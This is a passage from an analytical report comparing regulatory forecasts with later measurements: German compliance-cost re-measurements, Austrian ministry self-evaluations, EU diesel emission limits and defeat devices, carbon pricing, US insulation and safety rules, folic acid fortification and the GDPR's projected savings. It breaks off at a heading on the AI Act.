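The re-measurement usually happens two years after the rule takes effect, or later if authorities need several years to implement it. The Statistical Office agrees the timing with the ministry. According to the German federal government's report for 2020 (Bundesregierung 2021), statisticians ask the affected citizens, firms and authorities how much time and money they spend, and look up case numbers in statistics and studies. They check the number of cases, the time and the expenses for each requirement, which can reveal errors that cancel out in the total. They also look for unforeseen tasks. The report does not list hourly wages among the items checked, so an error in the standard wage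 tables might go unnoticed.

### What the statisticians found

In 2020 the Statistical Office re-measured 56 rules with 1,946 separate requirements. The federal government saw no clear pattern in the errors because ministries had overestimated some costs and underestimated others. This is a weak reason, since the pooled studies also contain both kinds of error, and in some of their samples overestimates of cost outnumber underestimates several times over. Without a count of each kind, we can conclude only that the errors did not all go in the same direction.

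The government's reports do describe a few cases in detail. In the table, a minus sign means a saving:

| Rule | Forecast (€ million a year) | Re-measured (€ million a year) | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance supervision, cost to business | 103 | 40 | 2.6 |
| Insurance supervision, cost to authorities | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Fuel emissions, cost to business | −37 | 30 | – |
| Minimum wage, higher pay | 9,600 | 2,900 | 3.3 |
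| Minimum wage, records of working time | 0 | 236 | 0 |
| Truck toll, paperwork | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.14 |

The government chose these cases because they were important or because the error was large, so they are a poor guide to the size of a typical error. They are more useful for seeing how a forecast goes wrong.

The insurance law put EU rules on insurers' finances into German law. It had 414 requirements, about a fifth of all those re-measured in 2020. The statisticians talked to experts from the financial regulator and the insurers' association and grouped the requirements into typical work processes. The association then sent a questionnaire to all its members, and 51 insurers replied, including large groups and small firms. Based on their answers, the yearly cost was €40 million instead of the estimated €103 million, because insurers handled many of the requirements together. If three reports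 need the same data, for example, an estimate that prices each report separately counts the data collection three times.

Insurers had some reason to exaggerate their costs in the questionnaire, since a high figure could help them argue for relief. If they did, the true cost was even lower and the forecast even less accurate. But the statisticians asked about whole processes, which may explain part of the gap.

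The fuel ordinance changed a quota that requires the fuel industry to cut greenhouse gas emissions, for example by replacing fossil fuel with biofuel. From December 2017, firms could count more options toward the quota, such as biogas from certain materials and electric vehicles. These options were cheaper than the biodiesel firms had been using. The ordinance also changed the formula so that selling diesel raised the required cut by more than selling petrol did. Diesel supplies twice as much energy as petrol on the German market, so the new formula made the quota more expensive to meet.

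The ministry expected the cheaper options to more than offset the new formula and save business €37 million a year. Firms hardly used them, and the ordinance cost business €30 million a year instead. The error was €67 million a year, and the forecast ratio is meaningless because the forecast cost was negative. Officials overestimated how much firms would use cheaper methods, much as the EPA seems to have expected too much innovation in its 1988 forecast for CFCs.

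### The minimum wage and the truck toll

The German government's report for 2018 (Bundesregierung, 2019) covers 59 re-measured rules with 636 requirements. The largest was the national minimum wage of €8.50 an hour, which took effect in January 2015. The ministry forecast that it would raise employers' yearly wage bill by €9.6 billion. The Statistical Office used an earnings survey to calculate how many more employees earned at least the minimum than in the year before, and put the increase in the wage bill at €2.9 billion.

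The previous year is a rough baseline. It counts pay rises that employers would have given anyway as a cost of the law, which makes the measured cost too high. If some employers ignored the minimum or cut jobs because of it, the measured cost would be lower than the cost of full compliance in the same jobs. But these distortions would have to be very large to explain a gap of €6.7 billion.

The ministry also greatly underestimated the cost of the same law's record-keeping rule. Employers in certain industries, and those with workers in small part-time jobs, must record when work starts and ends. The ministry forecast no extra cost because it assumed employers already had to do this to run their payroll properly. German officials call such expenses *Sowieso-Kosten* ("anyway costs") and leave them out of their estimates.

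The Statistical Office interviewed 150 firms by telephone and found that half had changed their record-keeping. For about half of the jobs covered, the records took an extra 1.3 minutes per worker per working day. Across these jobs, the extra time cost €236 million a year. The ministry had assumed that firms already did everything that proper payroll work required, but many did not.

The €236 million estimate is uncertain. If the true time was one minute instead of 1.3, the cost would be more than €50 million lower. The government states that re-measurement does not aim for a representative sample, because it is meant to produce a usable figure at modest expense. The government planned a representative survey of employers for a separate evaluation of the minimum wage.

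The truck toll case relies less on firms' own reports. In 2015 Germany extended the toll to more roads and to lighter trucks. The ministry forecast €436,000 a year in extra paperwork costs for business, but the cost was about €3.2 million, according to data from the transport authority and the toll operator. The main cause was almost 1.85 million additional inspections in which the haulier had to take part. The paperwork already existed, so the ministry's main error was in the quantity rather than the unit cost.

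### How large the corrections are in total

The Bundesregierung also publishes yearly totals for 2014 to 2020, which a single rule can change substantially. Rules from 2014 were originally expected to add €9.8 billion a year to business costs, but the corrected figure is €3.4 billion. For 2015 to 2017, the corrections are less than €0.2 billion a year. The reduction for 2014 is slightly smaller than the €6.7 billion correction for the minimum wage, which suggests that the year's other corrections raised estimated costs on balance.

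These totals also include changes that parliament made to the bills, so they do not measure forecasting errors alone. Figures for paperwork costs separate forecasting errors from parliament's changes better. Re-measurements in 2018 added a net total of about €300 million a year to the official figure for business, and the minimum wage accounted for €238 million of this. The next largest correction was €36 million, mostly because banks spent more than expected on recovery plans required by a law passed after the financial crisis. In 2020 the largest reduction from re-measurement was €26 million, for a law that makes banks report foreign customers' accounts to the tax authorities.

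The Council's running totals have also changed a lot. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat's *Jahresbericht 2021* (2021) put the yearly compliance cost that federal rules had added since 2011 at €10.7 billion, of which €4.1 billion fell on business. Its 2025 report puts the totals up to December 2021 at €8.1 billion and €1.4 billion. Lower business costs account for the whole reduction. Re-measurement may explain much of it, but the later figures also cover several more months of new rules.

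Re-measurement can't explain much of a revision for a more recent year. In its 2024 report, published by the Bundestag, the Council counted an increase of €0.4 billion for the year to June 2024. A year later, it gave a decrease of €1.8 billion for the same period. Most of the rules concerned had been in force for less than two years, so the statisticians would normally not have re-measured them yet. Such revisions may reflect changes made by parliament, so treating them all as forecasting errors could wrongly blame ministries.

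### Austria's self-evaluations

Austrian ministries must write an impact assessment for laws, regulations and other important projects, and must themselves evaluate the more significant ones within five years. Less significant projects need a simplified assessment but no evaluation. The evaluation covers whether the project met its goals, whether the expected effects occurred, and what it cost the federal budget. A central government office collects the results and sends them to parliament every year. These evaluations are broader than Germany's re-measurements, which cover only costs.

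The Austrian Parliamentary Budget Office (Budgetdienst) reviewed the 73 evaluations from 2024 in its *Bericht über die Wirkungsorientierte Folgenabschätzung 2024* (2025). The ministries judged that 51 of the 73 projects, or 70 percent, had achieved or exceeded the expected effect. They rated 16 as mostly successful, six as partly successful and none as having a negative result. The Budget Office points out that ministries tend to set targets they are very likely to meet. For example, the central milestone for new guidelines on free travel for pupils was publishing the guidelines.

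Ministries also rated three projects as fully successful even though each had missed one of its goals. One of them, a reform of civilian service (the alternative to military service), missed its goal of making the administration more efficient.

For most projects, parliament cannot check the ministry's verdict against the original forecast. It had received the impact assessment for only 20 of the 73 projects before they were adopted, and the assumptions behind most of the others are hard to find. Bills introduced by members of parliament or a committee need no impact assessment and do not appear in the later reports. Governments brought much of Austria's pandemic legislation into parliament this way.

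The Budget Office adds up the effects of the 73 projects on the federal budget. The ministries had planned €13.8 billion, and the actual figure was €17.8 billion. Almost the entire gap comes from one pandemic subsidy for firms that had lost revenue. The €2.0 billion planned for it covered the second and third rounds of payments, while the actual figure of €5.9 billion also includes the first, because the agency that paid the money did not separate the rounds. Without this subsidy, the planned and actual totals are almost equal, at €11.8 billion and €11.9 billion.

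Individual forecasts could be poor despite this agreement. The ministry expected 1,000 firms to apply for another pandemic subsidy, which compensated for losses, but 4,589 did. A fund for non-profit organisations paid out half of the planned €1.6 billion, though the ministry explained that the plan had been an upper limit.

The clearest failure among the 73 concerns the merger of 21 social insurance institutions into five. The government had forecast that it would save about €1 billion in staff and running costs between 2020 and 2023. Instead, the institutions spent €18 million more than the impact assessment had projected they would without the reform. In 2018 the Budget Office criticised the forecast because its assumptions were poorly justified and it was not broken down into quantities and prices. The ministry later rated the project as partly successful and listed nothing it could have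 done better.

The size of the forecast's error depends on the baseline. Austria's Court of Audit, which partly used projections, expected the institutions to spend €215 million more than they would have without the reform. When it assumed that costs would have grown faster without the reform, the excess was between €35 million and €134 million. None of these figures includes any savings.

The Budgetdienst also notes that parliament's budget committee has hardly discussed the evaluations and that weak evaluations have had no consequences. The Austrian reports are therefore better evidence of how ministries judge themselves than of how accurately they forecast.

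### Why Germany's results differ from the pooled studies

The German evidence has much less selection bias than the academic studies, because the Statistical Office re-measures dozens of rules a year, including many that economists would be unlikely to study. But it re-measured only 59 rules in 2018 and 56 in 2020, while the Council examines about 380 drafts a year, though many of those hardly affect costs.

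Re-measurement also leaves out benefits, which Germany has checked far less often than costs. By the end of 2018 the government had evaluated only about 20 laws under a 2013 scheme that also covers whether a law had its intended effects. The cost data come largely from the people who bear the costs, and the Statistical Office is not wholly independent of the forecasts, because ministries can ask it to help make them.

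The conflict between the German results and the claim that regulators usually overestimate costs may be smaller than it seems. The government's phrase "no clear pattern" describes the mix of errors across individual rules. The total forecast cost to business was much too high, at least for the 2014 rules, but one rule accounts for the overestimate. The totals for the next three years show no large error in either direction, although errors in individual rules may have cancelled out.

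Many German requirements also differ in that they concern records, applications and inspections, where the cost depends mainly on how long each case takes and how many cases there are. Firms cannot switch to a cheaper substitute for these tasks the way they did for CFCs, though the insurance case shows that they can still save by combining them.

Another difference is that many German rules are meant to save money. In 2015, Germany introduced a "one in, one out" target for offsetting new costs to business. Among the government rules that counted toward this target between March 2018 and December 2020, 121 raised businesses' yearly compliance costs and 80 lowered them.

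If a ministry exaggerated the effect of every rule by a quarter, it would forecast a cost of €125 million for a rule that costs €100 million, and a saving of €125 million for a rule that saves €100 million. It would overestimate the cost of the first rule but underestimate the cost of the second, because firms would save less than forecast. A sample with many rules of both kinds would show no clear pattern in costs, even though every forecast was exaggerated. The pooled studies mostly cover rules that impose costs, so the same exaggeration would appear in them as overestimated costs. The German fuel ordinance and the Austrian merger both fit this explanation, but two cases cannot establish it.

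The "one in, one out" target may also encourage low forecasts of costs and high forecasts of savings. In its balance for January 2015 to March 2018, the government counted the original forecasts, not the re-measurements. A ministry could therefore keep the credit for a forecast saving that did not occur.

Researchers could test both explanations by sorting the re-measured rules into those meant to raise costs and those meant to lower them, then counting the errors in each group. They could start with OnDEA, the online database where Germany publishes its cost estimates for individual laws.

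## Measured benefits and side effects

German statisticians re-measure what a rule costs but not whether it works. That gap matters because OMB's ratings suggest that American agencies overestimated benefits far more often than they underestimated them. Checking a benefit forecast requires a physical measurement, such as of exhaust emissions, or a comparison group.

### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

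The EU's "Euro" standards limit how much of each pollutant a new car may emit per kilometre. The pollutants include nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that form when an engine burns fuel. One of these gases, nitrogen dioxide, is linked to childhood asthma. Carmakers need official approval for each new model, and until 2017 cars were tested for NOx for this approval only in a laboratory, where they ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analysed their exhaust.

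The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the limits for diesel cars with measurements on the road. ICCT (2014) gives these figures, in milligrams of NOx per kilometre:

| Standard | Limit | Measured on the road | Road figure divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 (2000) | 500 | About 1,000 | 2 |
| Euro 4 (2005) | 250 | About 800 | 3 |
| Euro 5 (2009) | 180 | About 800 | 4 |
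| Euro 6 (2014) | 80 | About 600 | 7 |

The limit fell by 84 percent, while emissions on the road fell by 40 percent. The last step, to Euro 6, is the least certain because the Euro 6 figure comes from the organisation's analysis of road tests from several sources, while the earlier figures come from a 2011 study by other researchers.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2005) for Euro 5 proposed cutting the NOx limit for diesel cars from 250 to 200 mg/km. Officials sent carmakers, suppliers and others a questionnaire about the cost of various limits, and three independent experts checked the answers. A computer model predicted that Euro 5 would cut NOx from cars and vans in 2020 by 16 percent, or 135,000 tonnes, of which 104,000 tonnes would come from diesel vehicles.

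The EU adopted a stricter limit than the officials had proposed, so the cut should have been larger than forecast. But Euro 5 diesels emitted about as much on the road as Euro 4 diesels, so diesel cars delivered almost none of the predicted benefit. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2018) found the same pattern in more than 700,000 roadside measurements from 2011 to 2017, with average emissions between 1,000 and 1,150 milligrams for every generation from Euro 2 to Euro 5.

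The soot forecast was probably more reliable. Officials set the soot limit so low that carmakers would have to fit a filter, which works whenever the engine runs. Most of the predicted health benefit depended on this forecast, since officials expected less soot to prevent about 2,300 deaths a year and less ozone, which forms partly from NOx, to prevent 275.

### How far above the limit Euro 6 cars were

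*Experimental Assessment of NOx Emissions from 73 Euro 6 Diesel Passenger Cars* (2015) reports average emissions of 40 to 70 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the official laboratory cycle, depending on the technology, which is below the limit of 80.

Road tests gave different results. *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues, 2014) analysed data from portable instruments on 15 diesel cars, which covered 6,400 kilometres in 97 trips. On average the cars emitted 7.1 times the Euro 6 limit. The best car just met the limit, and the two worst emitted 24 and 25 times the limit.

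Those two cars greatly raise the often-quoted average of seven times the limit. If 7.1 is a plain average across the 15 cars, the other 13 average about 4.4. That is close to the result of a British study of 39 Euro 6 diesels, described in Imperial College London's *Cars under new EU rules produce 4.5x more pollution on average*. Transport & Environment's roadside figure, 450 milligrams, is between five and six times the limit. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which includes an evaluation of Euro 6, cites tests by the Commission's own research centre in which early Euro 6 diesels emitted almost three times the limit. Real emissions were therefore probably between three and six times the limit.

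Euro 6 still removed a lot of NOx, possibly more than the limits implied. The limit fell by 100 milligrams per kilometre between Euro 5 and Euro 6, but by Transport & Environment's figures, emissions on the road fell by at least 550, because Euro 5 cars were much dirtier than officials had reason to expect. Subtracting the new limit from the old one is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the benefit, since actual emissions can differ from each limit by a different amount.

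### Why the assessments missed it

The laboratory test left out hills, hard acceleration, air conditioning and most kinds of weather. Franco and colleagues found that a sizable share of the NOx came in spikes of a few seconds, when a car pulled away from a standstill or climbed a slope, and that few of these spikes came from extreme driving. A carmaker that tuned its engines to the test could keep fuel consumption low and meet the limit in the laboratory without controlling emissions on an ordinary journey.

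Some carmakers also cheated. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that 11 million of its diesel vehicles worldwide contained a "defeat device", which recognised the laboratory test and switched the emission controls fully on only during it. A later ICCT analysis of 1,400 controlled tests by government authorities found suspiciously high NOx in 85 percent of the tests on Euro 5 diesels and 77 percent of those on early Euro 6 diesels. The ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and a high reading does not prove that a device was present, but the results suggest that the problem went well beyond one company.

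The officials who prepared Euro 5 worked largely with laboratory values. They plotted the approval results of existing diesel cars to judge which limits were feasible, and they chose the number of vehicles approved under the new standard as the core indicator of its success. By that indicator, a car that emits 80 milligrams in the laboratory test counts towards the standard's success even if it emits 600 on the motorway.

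One passage in the 2005 assessment shows that the advisers understood the incentive. Many petrol cars then emitted far less than their limit allowed, and the advisers expected their emissions to rise toward it as carmakers found cheaper ways to pass the test. The same reasoning, applied to diesel cars on the road, predicts much of what happened.

A European Parliament committee of inquiry concluded that carmakers already had the technology to meet the Euro 5 and 6 limits in real driving when the EU adopted them. According to the committee's conclusions, as reproduced by the trade site Automotive Online, the Commission had known since at least 2004 or 2005, while it was preparing those limits, that cars emitted more on the road than in laboratory tests. The Commission's research centre reported a significant gap in 2011, four years before the Volkswagen scandal, according to the European Court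 of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

Carbon dioxide emissions show the same pattern, even without defeat devices. The European Court of Auditors reports that the average new car's official emissions fell by almost 31 percent between 2001 and 2016, while its emissions on the road fell by 9 percent. Road emissions were 7 percent above the official figure in 2001 and 40 percent above it in 2016.

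### What changed when the test moved to the road

From September 2017, new car models also had to pass an on-road test with portable instruments. The first version allowed them 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, 2.1 times the limit. The European Court of Auditors thinks the test would have achieved more if the EU had kept to the 128 milligrams first proposed. Even so, the 2022 evaluation found that most of the savings from Euro 6 came after this test began.

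Lorries are a rough comparison group for cars. They use similar technology to control NOx, but regulators began checking them on the road earlier. ICCT (2017) reported that Euro VI lorries, unlike Euro 6 cars, do not systematically emit much more NOx in everyday use than in certification, and said the different rules were the likely explanation. The International Transport Forum, a transport body linked to the OECD, noted that an average modern 30-tonne lorry emitted less NOx than an average modern diesel car. However, the Commission's evaluators found that Euro VI lorries still emit far too much at low speeds and with light loads, which is how they drive in cities. The new car test also leaves out some conditions, including very short trips and severe temperatures.

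The evaluation contains a pair of numbers that look like a triumph for the forecasters:

| | Forecast cut in NOx by 2020 | Modelled fall in NOx |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and vans | 24% | 22% (2014–2020) |
| Lorries and buses | 37% | 36% (2013–2020) |

The forecast and the later figures are not really comparable. The forecast compared emissions in 2020 with what they would have been if Euro 5 had stayed in force. The later figures appear to describe the fall over time, which would include the effect of scrapping older vehicles that would have been scrapped anyway. Only a fifth of cars and vans met Euro 6 in 2020. If each of them emitted 50 to 70 percent less than a Euro 5 vehicle and drove about as far, total emissions would be only 10 to 14 percent lower. New cars tend to be driven further than old ones, so the true effect may be larger, but it seems unlikely to reach 22 percent.

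The evaluators also had to use a model for both rows. The impact assessments had suggested that the national approval authorities monitor the effects, but the EU did not include a reporting requirement in the standards.

Euro 6 is also one of the few cases in which costs exceeded the forecast. The equipment cost more per car than officials had estimated, and they had left out other compliance costs, such as testing. The size of the overrun is uncertain because only three manufacturers supplied cost data.

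Carbon monoxide from cars fell by about 70 percent although its limit had not changed, which the evaluators credit to the soot filters. Ammonia, also a pollutant, increased. Many diesel vehicles inject urea into the exhaust to reduce NOx, and some of it escapes as ammonia. Regulators had foreseen this for lorries and set a limit, yet Euro VI lorries emitted about 75 percent more ammonia than their predecessors. Cars had no ammonia limit. Carmakers have begun to fit an extra catalyst to remove the ammonia, but this can produce nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas.

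### The price of carbon

Unlike a car standard, which limits each vehicle's emissions but not the total, the EU emissions trading system, which began in 2005, caps the total greenhouse gas emissions of power stations and heavy industry. Firms must hand in one allowance for every tonne they emit, and they can trade allowances at a price set by the market. Officials therefore have to forecast that price, which determines how much a firm gains by investing in cleaner equipment.

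In its 2008 impact assessment for the EU's 2020 climate targets, the Commission expected emission allowances to cost about €30 in 2020. By 2013 they had fallen below €5. The financial crisis had reduced industrial output, so firms needed fewer allowances, but legislators had fixed the cap years in advance. Firms could also use cheap credits from projects outside the EU. They had accumulated about 2 billion spare allowances, roughly as many as the whole system used in a year.

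Emissions stayed under the cap, as promised, but partly for reasons unrelated to the policy. The economists Bel and Joseph, for example, attributed the fall in the EU's carbon dioxide emissions to weak growth rather than climate policy. The forecasters' main error was in estimating what emissions would have been without the policy.

The average price in 2020 was about €25, giving a ratio of 1.2, so the forecast looks accurate if checked only in that year. But by then the EU had intervened to fix the system by delaying auctions and then, from 2019, moving surplus allowances into a reserve. Without those changes the price would almost certainly have been lower.

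The next forecast was too low. In 2014 the Commission expected a price of about €40 in 2030 under its preferred target, but the price passed €50 in 2021 and briefly reached €100 in 2023. The EU had again changed the rule, adopting a much stricter target for 2030, and an energy crisis had pushed power stations back toward coal. Neither error is strong evidence about how well the Commission's models described the firms, because price forecasts also depend on assumptions about the economy and future legislation.

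### Models of carbon pricing

Academic modelling teams have worked on the reverse question of how far a given carbon price will cut emissions. They are not regulators, but their results reach governments through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

Tol (2022), in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, compared 24 of these models with five studies of carbon prices that governments had introduced. For each model, he divided the percentage cut in emissions in 2030 by the carbon price in dollars per tonne. Three of the studies found a cut of about 0.12 percent per dollar, and the other two found larger cuts. Of the 24 models, 21 predicted a larger effect than those three studies found, two predicted a smaller one, and one was close.

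The models' predictions ranged from 0.0042 to 4.8 percent per dollar, a factor of more than 1,000. The range reflects both the models and the way Tol measures the effect. A price of $50 would cut emissions by 6 percent at 0.12 percent per dollar, but by an impossible 240 percent at 4.8 percent per dollar. The effect per dollar cannot be constant, because firms make the cheapest cuts first. The same model will therefore tend to look more effective by this measure when it is run with a low price than with a high one.

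The comparison has other weaknesses. The models typically simulate the cheapest possible policy, with a uniform price and no other distortions, but real carbon taxes have exemptions and overlap with other rules. The models also give firms until 2030 to replace their equipment, while a study of an existing tax may cover only the first few years. The benchmark is weak because it consists of only five studies, and their results differ. Tol, who has criticised the IPCC for years, makes his conclusion conditional on more studies confirming it.

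Still, his objection to the models applies to many official forecasts, which describe a policy as an economist would design it rather than the messier version governments then adopt.

Tol also cites two studies that estimated how many subsidised purchases would have happened without the subsidy. In one, 70 percent of the households that bought a subsidised electric car would have bought one anyway. In the other, the figure for subsidised biomass boilers was 55 percent. Counting every subsidised car as a result of the subsidy would overstate its effect more than threefold.

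### Insulated homes

Assigning a policy at random is the most reliable way to find its effect, but researchers can seldom do it. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram came close in a 2018 study of the Weatherization Assistance Program, through which the US government pays to insulate the homes of low-income families. This is a spending programme, not a rule, but its forecasts work in much the same way. An auditor enters details of the house into a computer model, which predicts the energy savings from each measure.

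The economists studied about 30,000 eligible households in Michigan. They could not decide who got insulation, so they chose some households at random and put a lot of effort into helping them apply. About 6 percent of these households took part, compared with roughly 1 percent of the rest. Because they chose at random, any difference in energy use between the two groups must come from the additional insulated homes.

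Insulation reduced energy use by 10 to 20 percent, but the model had predicted more than three times those savings. The work cost about twice the value of the energy it saved. Even with the benefits of lower emissions included, the average return was about minus 7.8 percent a year.

The economists found no significant rise in indoor temperatures, although a common explanation for such shortfalls is that people turn up the heating once it costs less. Christensen and colleagues later studied the same programme in Illinois and attributed most of a similar gap to bias in the engineering model and uneven workmanship.

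The winner's curse probably adds to the problem, because auditors generally install only measures whose predicted savings exceed their cost, which favours measures whose savings were overestimated. The trial covered one programme in one state and measured households that needed a lot of persuasion to apply, so it cannot show what insulation would save elsewhere.

### Deaths at work

Seong and Mendeloff, whose 2004 study supplied six of OMB's ratings, used another physical measure, the number of workers killed. Since around 1990, OSHA had published estimates of how many deaths its new safety standards would prevent. They compared those estimates with later deaths from the kinds of accident each standard addressed. OSHA had usually overestimated how many deaths the standards would prevent, and OMB recorded no later benefit for three of them.

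Deaths are a good measure because employers can hardly hide them or classify them as something else, but they are so rare that a modest benefit is hard to detect. If 120 workers a year die in accidents of some kind and a standard prevents 12 of these deaths, the yearly number would still vary by about 11 in either direction through chance alone, so comparing one year before with one year after would often miss the effect. Several years of data reduce this problem, but the number of workers or the way they work may change in that time. A finding of no benefit therefore means that any benefit was too small to detect, which still contradicts a forecast of a large one.

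OSHA generally assumed in its estimates that every employer would comply fully. Officials forecasting car emissions assumed that cars that passed the test would perform as well on the road, and the insulation model depended on installers following the manual. Each forecast described what a measure could achieve under good conditions, while evaluators measured what it achieved in ordinary use. This difference tends to make benefit forecasts too high.

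### Folic acid in flour

Firms sometimes do more than a rule requires. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered millers to add folic acid, a B vitamin, to enriched flour and similar products starting in 1998. Women who get too little folic acid early in pregnancy are more likely to have a baby with a neural tube defect, a severe malformation of the brain or spine.

The FDA forecast that requiring folic acid in enriched grain products would prevent about 116 births a year with neural tube defects. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that affected pregnancies fell from about 4,000 a year in the mid-1990s to about 3,000 by 1999 and 2000. Some of the gap arises because the forecast covered only births, and many affected pregnancies end before birth, but that cannot explain a gap this large. Grosse and colleagues redid the economic analysis in 2005 and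 also concluded that the decline was greater than anyone had forecast.

The evaluation compared rates before and after fortification, with no untreated group, because nearly everyone in the country ate the new flour. Better prenatal screening or campaigns for vitamin pills could explain part of the fall. But rates also fell sharply in Canada and Chile after those countries began to fortify flour, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

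The FDA's prediction was wrong partly because it underestimated how much folic acid people would eat. Choumenkovitch and colleagues estimated in 2002 that intake had risen about twice as much as projected. Millers added more than the minimum, probably so that flour would still contain the required amount after months on a shelf. The vitamin costs very little, so adding extra was the cheapest way to comply with the law. For carmakers, by contrast, better NOx control on the road meant more expensive equipment or higher fuel consumption, and until 2017 it would not have improved their results in any official test.

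The FDA had kept the required amount of folic acid low partly because high intakes can mask the signs of vitamin B12 deficiency, which mostly affects older people. When millers added more than the agency had forecast, they increased both the benefit and the exposure it had been trying to limit.

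## Predictions about data protection and AI rules in the EU

The EU's digital laws have no physical outcome to measure, such as exhaust emissions or birth defects. Officials supported the two best-known laws, on personal data and artificial intelligence, partly with estimates of what firms would save or spend. Evaluators can now partly check the estimate for the data law, but the estimate for the AI law mostly concerns duties that do not apply yet.

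### The saving forecast for data protection

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organisations handle information about identifiable people. It replaced a 1995 directive that member states had written into national law in different ways, so a firm active across the EU faced 27 sets of rules. In its 2012 impact assessment, the European Commission gave the example of a retail chain with a head office in one country and shops in 14 others. The chain had to register its data processing in ten of the 15 countries, and legal advice and fees came to €12,475.

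Officials predicted that a single regulation would remove nearly all costs of this kind and save businesses about €2.3 billion a year, after subtracting the cost of new duties. The assumptions in the annex multiply out to that figure:

| Change | Cases | Cost per case | Frequency | Effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more differing national rules | 2.9 million | €5,000 | Every 5 years | €2,911 million saved |
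| No more registration with authorities | 650,000 | €200 | Yearly | €130 million saved |
| Clearer information for the public | 8.8 million | €100 | Once, spread over 5 years | €176 million spent |
| Records that show compliance | 8.8 million | €200 | Every 3 years | €582 million spent |
| Reporting data breaches | 1,000 | €20,000 | Yearly | €20 million spent |
| **Net saving** | | | | **€2,263 million** |

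The annex ends with a different net saving, €1.56 billion. The two figures differ by almost exactly the part of the one-off cost of clearer information that the table defers to later years, so the lower figure is probably the first-year saving and the higher one a yearly average.

The saving depends on the first row, where the 2.9 million comes from a chain of assumptions. Officials started with the EU's 21 million businesses and assumed that the old directive imposed paperwork on 42 percent of them. This figure came from 383 replies from a panel of small firms that had volunteered to answer questions. Of these firms, 36 percent had a privacy page on their website and 48 percent had told people how they used their data, and 42 is the midpoint. A survey had found that 21 percent of retailers sold to consumers in other EU countries, and officials applied that share to every kind of business,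 including firms with fewer than ten employees. They then assumed, without giving a source, that half of these firms had a branch or agent in the other countries. Finally, they counted each firm once for every foreign country.

In the survey, 13 percent of retailers sold in at least four other EU countries. Officials took this to mean that 573,000 businesses had a branch or agent in four other countries. These businesses account for 79 percent of the cost that the GDPR was supposed to remove. Without them, the new duties would cost about €30 million a year more than firms save.

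Officials calculated the cost of the new duties for only 42 percent of firms, the share that already obeyed the old rules. If the new law led the other 12 million businesses to inform people and keep records too, their extra paperwork would cost about €1 billion a year and nearly halve the forecast saving. Better enforcement, one of the reform's aims, would therefore make that saving harder to achieve.

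The unit cost of €5,000 is made up of ten hours of legal advice at €250 an hour, €2,000 for translation and ten hours of office work. More than half of the firms on the panel had never paid for legal advice on data protection. Of those that could give a price, about 70% had paid €700 or less. But nearly half of the panel handled no data about people abroad, so their bills are weak evidence of what a firm with foreign branches pays.

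The €2.3 billion also covers only administrative costs. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012) separately put the cost of data protection officers, whom larger firms would have to appoint, at €320 million a year. Officials estimated that a formal study of a project's privacy risks would cost between €14,000 and €149,000, but they did not calculate a total because the cost would vary so much.

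The British government assessed the same proposal in November 2012 and reached the opposite conclusion about whether it would save money. According to the law firm Hunton, the Ministry of Justice thought the burdens would "far outweigh" the benefits.

### What happened to the saving

The claim that common rules would virtually eliminate the costs of legal fragmentation is the easiest part of the forecast to check. The Commission first reviewed the GDPR in June 2020 and concluded that the law had met most of its objectives and that harmonisation was increasing, but that "a certain level of fragmentation" remained, according to *Commission report* (2020), a press release on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The second review, in 2024, was less favourable. Mildebrath and Faucheux (2024), in *Second report on the application of the GDPR*, summarise its concerns as divergent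 national interpretations, difficult cooperation between authorities, and obstacles for organisations trying to comply.

Officials correctly predicted that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would make data protection rules more uniform across the EU, but they overestimated by how much. This was partly because they had wanted to remove explicit room for national variation, and some of it remained in the law after negotiations. For example, each country sets the age, between 13 and 16, at which children can consent to online services without their parents.

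By the officials' figures, the reform breaks even if it removes about 22 percent of the cost of fragmentation. If it removes half, the net saving is about €0.8 billion a year, roughly a third of the forecast. The reviews reported "increasing harmonisation" but did not estimate how much money it saved, so their findings are compatible with either result, and also with a net cost.

The 2012 assessment listed indicators for later evaluations. The first was the time and money that firms spend complying with the law in other member states, which the Commission was to measure through regular surveys. An evaluator could have used those figures to calculate a forecast ratio. But seven years after the law began to apply, France's data protection authority, CNIL (2025), was still preparing for an economic ex post assessment.

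The forecast of data breach reports is easier to criticise. The GDPR requires organisations in every sector to report breaches, a duty that had previously applied under EU law only to telecoms. Officials extrapolated from 319 breaches reported to the British authority to assume 3,000 reports a year from telecoms. They expected only 1,000 more from all other sectors. But 7 percent of the firms on their panel had experienced a breach. If that share applied to the 8.8 million firms in the calculation, more than 600,000 would have had at least one. Even if those breaches were spread over ten years and only one in ten needed reporting, authorities would receive about 6,000 extra reports a year.

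However, the €20,000 that officials assumed each report would cost was probably too high, since only one firm on the panel had spent more than €2,000 on informing the people affected. The two errors partly cancel out, so a total close to €20 million would not show that officials had correctly estimated how often firms lose data.

In the assessment, officials also did not anticipate some of the law's effects. They expected the new one-stop shop, under which a firm deals with a single authority, to make enforcement more consistent, but the 2024 review reported difficult cooperation between authorities. They also expected stricter rules to make consumers more confident online and to encourage firms to invent privacy-friendly technology. They acknowledged that new requirements could restrict businesses to some extent.

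CNIL notes that the GDPR has led to numerous papers on its economic impact. Economists have looked for effects on apps, investment and firms' use of data, none of which the 2012 estimate of €2.3 billion includes. That estimate concentrated on the cost of differing national rules and of reporting duties. The studies therefore cannot show whether it was too high or too low, but they can show that it covered a small part of the law's economic effect. Some of the work also comes from interested parties. Amazon, for example, helped pay for *Unlocking growth*, although the two economists who wrote it, Decarolis and Firullo, are solely responsible for its contents.

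### The forecasts for the AI Act

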